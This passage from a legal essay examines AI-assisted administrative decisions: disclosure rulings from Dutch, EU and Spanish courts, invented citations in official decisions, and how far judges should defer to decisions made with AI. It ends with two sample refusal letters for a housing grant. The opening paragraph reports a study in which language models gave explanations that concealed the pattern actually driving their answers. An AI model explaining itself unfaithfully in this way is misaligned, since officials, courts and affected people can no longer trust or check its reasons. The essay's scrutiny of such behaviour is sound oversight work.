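The reasons a model gives for a proposal may not be the ones that produced it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed language models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote explanations that did not mention the pattern. Today's models are far more capable and may describe their reasoning more faithfully. Courts sometimes find that officials have hidden their motives too. In 2019 the US Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for asking about citizenship in the census because it seemed contrived. But a judge can question an official under oath, which is not possible with a model.

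### What the people affected may see

Reasons are of limited use to people who do not know that an AI system was involved. British MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights warn in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware of AI that affects their rights, and that it may be unclear why a system produced its result. The Home Office, for instance, said in reply to a freedom-of-information request that it would not tell asylum-seekers about the AI summaries of their interviews, because the summaries are an additional aid and officials must still review the full transcript. It also refused to publish the instructions it gives the model, citing security. By contrast, Mondaq reports that Ontario's directive requires the provincial government to disclose the use of AI in decisions that directly affect members of the public, although it creates no new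 way to challenge those decisions.

Three European courts have ordered more disclosure than the Home Office offers. In the first case, environmental groups challenged permits for Dutch livestock farms near protected nature areas. Authorities had granted the permits with the help of AERIUS, a program that calculates how much nitrogen a farm will deposit in those areas. In May 2017 the Dutch Council of State warned that such a program can be a "black box" for outsiders and leave them at a disadvantage in court. It required the ministers responsible to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program in full, in good time, in an accessible form and without being asked, so that people could check the choices, or have an expert check them, and make reasoned objections. Because the duty covers choices as well as data, it would extend to the threshold for the home grants.

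In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-information company, had found her not creditworthy enough. The EU's Court of Justice held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because she could not understand it. It may be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have led to a different result. A company that claims trade secrets prevent this must show the information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests case by case.

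This right applies to automated decisions in the sense of Article 22 GDPR, which include a score if the recipient draws strongly on it. If a caseworker had really weighed the matter, the resident would have to rely on the ordinary duty to give reasons. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role that a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Article 86 will probably make little difference in practice until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply.

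In Spain, the dispute was over the source code of BOSCO, a government program that electricity suppliers use to check whether a household qualifies for a discount on its bill. Civio, a Spanish transparency foundation, suspected errors and asked for the code. A court refused in December 2021, in a ruling that Ponce Solé publicly called bad, and Civio lost again on appeal. In September 2025 the Supreme Court reversed these decisions and ordered the government to hand over the code. It held that the state's intellectual property did not outweigh the public interest in checking a program that decides on social rights, and that the security risks the government cited did not justify secrecy. Outside scrutiny can also help find weaknesses in the code.

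The code of a fixed-rule program such as BOSCO shows what happens to every applicant, but a language model's code would show very little, since the same code can run very different models. Equivalent disclosure would cover the instructions, the documents the office supplied, the exact version of the model and its test results. On the Spanish court's reasoning, the Home Office's refusal to publish its instructions would be hard to defend. The test from *Dun & Bradstreet* is easier to apply to language models. The city could run the resident's file 50 times with her landlord's demolition notice and 50 times without it, then tell her, for example, that the model proposed a refusal in 41 runs with the notice and 6 without it. She would then know that the notice had affected the model's proposals and could argue about the notice.

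### Decisions that contain inventions

Language models sometimes invent sources, and since 2025 courts have found invented material in official decisions as well as in lawyers' filings. In October 2025 the Bombay High Court annulled a tax assessment against the company KMG Wires. The tax officer had relied on three court decisions that do not exist and had wrongly found that a supplier had not answered the authority's questions. The judges warned that officials who decide on people's rights must verify AI results and not rely on them blindly, and they sent the case back for a new assessment.

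In Canada, an adjudicator relied on a "phantom" citation when removing the refugee status of a man who had lived in the country since 2016. Mach (2026) reports in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* that a Federal Court judge held that the error undermined the decision. A citation to a source that can't be found does not prove that AI produced it, since people also miscopy references, but the effect on the man is the same either way.

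The third case concerns a general policy. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), an article on a small journalism site, reports that a US federal judge found that the federal health department had based its teenage pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist. The false citations appeared where the law required evidence and the department had none. If that account is right, the department's problem was more than careless footnotes, because correcting them would have left the policy without support.

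An invented case or fact matters legally to the extent that the decision depends on it. If an official cites a non-existent case for a rule that every textbook confirms, a court may well conclude that the result would have been the same. An invented fact about the applicant is more serious, because an authority that decides on incorrect facts has misused its discretion, whatever the source of the mistake. An invention in a lawyer's brief usually doesn't affect the decision. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Faults Federal Government Lawyer for Apparent AI Hallucination* (2026) gives an example from an immigration detention case in Michigan. The government's lawyer had quoted a ruling, *Taylor v. Hott*, but the cited page was from a case about commercial arbitration. Judge Hala Jarbou reprimanded the government without imposing a sanction, and dismissed the detainee's petition because the government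 had meanwhile agreed to release him on bond.

An invented source also helps an applicant prove that nobody checked at least part of the reasons, which is otherwise very hard to prove. In the Canadian visa case *Haghshenas*, the court largely assumed that the officer who signed the decision had made it. But anyone who had looked up an invented source would have found that it did not exist. This is also the easiest mistake to find, since one search is enough. An omitted letter leaves no such trace, and if models stop inventing sources, applicants will lose the clearest sign that nobody checked the draft.

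### Whether courts should still defer

Courts examine facts and procedure fairly closely but defer to the authority on the choice itself. EU judges, for example, intervene in complex assessments only if the authority has made a manifest error. Courts defer partly because the legislature gave the choice to the authority, and partly because they assume that the authority knows the field better than they do and has weighed the case itself. If an AI system did the weighing, that last assumption is false, and the authority's expertise may have had little influence on the result.

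Covilla would still apply the manifest-error standard to decisions made with AI, but more strictly for some systems than others. He argues that judges should look harder at a system that applies subjective criteria, as in approving a loan, than at one that issues parking fines. They should also defer less to off-the-shelf systems than to those an authority built or commissioned for the task, because a general product is less likely to have been adapted to the legal requirements. He compares a tailor-made system to an internal directive, in which the authority has decided beforehand how it will handle certain cases. Judges should also consult a court-appointed expert rather than simply trust certificates from public agencies.

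Offices increasingly use general language models, which are off-the-shelf products, so close review would become common under Covilla's criterion. His distinction between off-the-shelf and tailor-made products is a little crude, though. One city can give a general model the ordinance and its guidelines and test it carefully on 500 files, while another may use a tailor-made program that nobody has tested. Evidence of testing seems a better guide for a judge than the product's origin.

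Ponce Solé thinks courts should not defer to automated decisions for now. He wants rigorous review, known in American law as "hard look", because Spanish law regulates these systems poorly and their errors can affect thousands of people at once. The review would focus on two linked procedures, one in which the authority approves the system and one in which it decides the case. If the authority skipped the first, he thinks the individual decisions should be void. He expects close review to become less important as regulation and supervision improve, and he accepts that judges must respect the separation of powers. Alejandro Huergo, another Spanish administrative lawyer, wants courts to review decisions made with AI as closely as those made without it.

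The American scholar Cary Coglianese, whom Ponce Solé cites in support, is more optimistic. He thinks courts will not always defer to agencies, and that agencies will have to explain a system's purpose and broadly how it works, show that they studied the main design options, and probably prove by audits that it produces the intended results. But he is almost certain that they will be able to do so. That may be true of a federal agency with its own statisticians, but it is doubtful for a town that rents its software.

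Judicial deference to the city makes sense to the extent that the city made the choice. If the council set the rate of 80 per cent, judges have good reason not to replace it with 90, even if a program applied the council's rate. If a language model proposed €4,100 and the caseworker clicked "accept" without being able to explain the figure, there is no official's judgement for the judges to defer to. Judges should show the usual restraint if the caseworker examined the proposal and defended it with reasons of her own.

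German courts give examiners a margin of assessment partly because a judge cannot recreate an oral examination or the examiner's experience with other candidates. This reason does not apply to software, because a court can have an expert rerun the system on the same file with one fact changed, as long as the city has kept the version it used. Courts can also check calculations directly. In 2022 the Paris administrative court annulled a pupil's assignment to the sixth school on their list because the placement system had relied on incorrect points.

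Ponce Solé expects some judges to trust the technology too much, stick to the first figure they see or leave the decision to the experts. He proposes training and perhaps a permanent body of court experts. Wolswinkel's study for the Council of Europe warns that judges who do not understand a system may defer even more than before. An expert report on the model could also easily cost more than the €6,500 in dispute, so most applicants would depend on a test that someone else had already paid for, such as an audit that the city has to publish or a report from an earlier case.

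### Two refusals

Suppose the city refuses the resident's application. Her file contains the therapist's report, according to which she "bathes independently", her own letter about the bathtub and a notice that her landlord intends to demolish the building. The city could send her this letter:

> We assessed your application with our digital eligibility system. You scored 34 points; the minimum is 40. The therapist's report confirms that you bathe independently. Your impairment therefore does not substantially restrict your daily life. The city has considered the purpose of the ordinance, your personal situation and the principle of proportionality, and has exercised its discretion to refuse the grant.

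Or it could send her this one:

> I accept that your income is below the limit and that your arthritis substantially restricts your daily life. The therapist wrote that you bathe independently, but you have not used the bathtub since March, and you told me by telephone on 4 November that you wash at the sink. I have still decided not to pay for a level shower in your present flat. Your landlord has a demolition permit and your lease ends on 31 March. The work would take until January, so you could use the shower for about three months. I considered paying part of the cost, but you cannot pay the rest. The city also refused both earlier applications for buildings that were due for demolition within six months. Our equipment service will lend you a bath lift until you move. The therapist considers it safe for you. You can apply now for a grant for your new flat. A computer program summarised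 your file and proposed a refusal because it did not rate your impairment as substantial. I read the file and disagree with that assessment.

The first letter would probably fail review. In it, the city treats the score as a finding about her daily life and does not mention her own letter, which is the only other evidence and contradicts the score. The city could have cleared up this doubt with a telephone call, and its failure to do so would probably be enough to annul the refusal under the EU duty of care. An English court might hesitate to overturn the refusal for the missing call alone, but ignoring her letter would be a separate error. The city's last sentence is also confused, because if her impairment is not substantial, the condition has not been met and the city has no discretion to exercise. The mention of purpose and proportionality is therefore a formula that does not show what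 the city considered.

A court would probably uphold the second letter. It separates the condition from the choice, resolves the contradiction in the evidence, and bases the refusal on a fact relevant to whether the money would be well spent. The official considered paying less, offered something milder than a bare refusal, and compared the case with earlier ones. She also disclosed what the system had proposed and why she disagreed. In the city's statistics, this case would count as agreement with the system because she and the system both proposed a refusal, even though she had rejected its only argument.

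The resident could still win if the lease actually ran for another two years, if the city had paid for a shower in a third condemned building, or if the file had no record of a call on 4 November. A model could have written every sentence of the second letter, including the one about the call. A careful judge would therefore ask for the note of the call, the copy of the permit and the log of when the official opened the documents.

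If a court annulled the first refusal, the city could check the demolition permit and send the second letter, and the resident would get a bath lift some months later than she could have.
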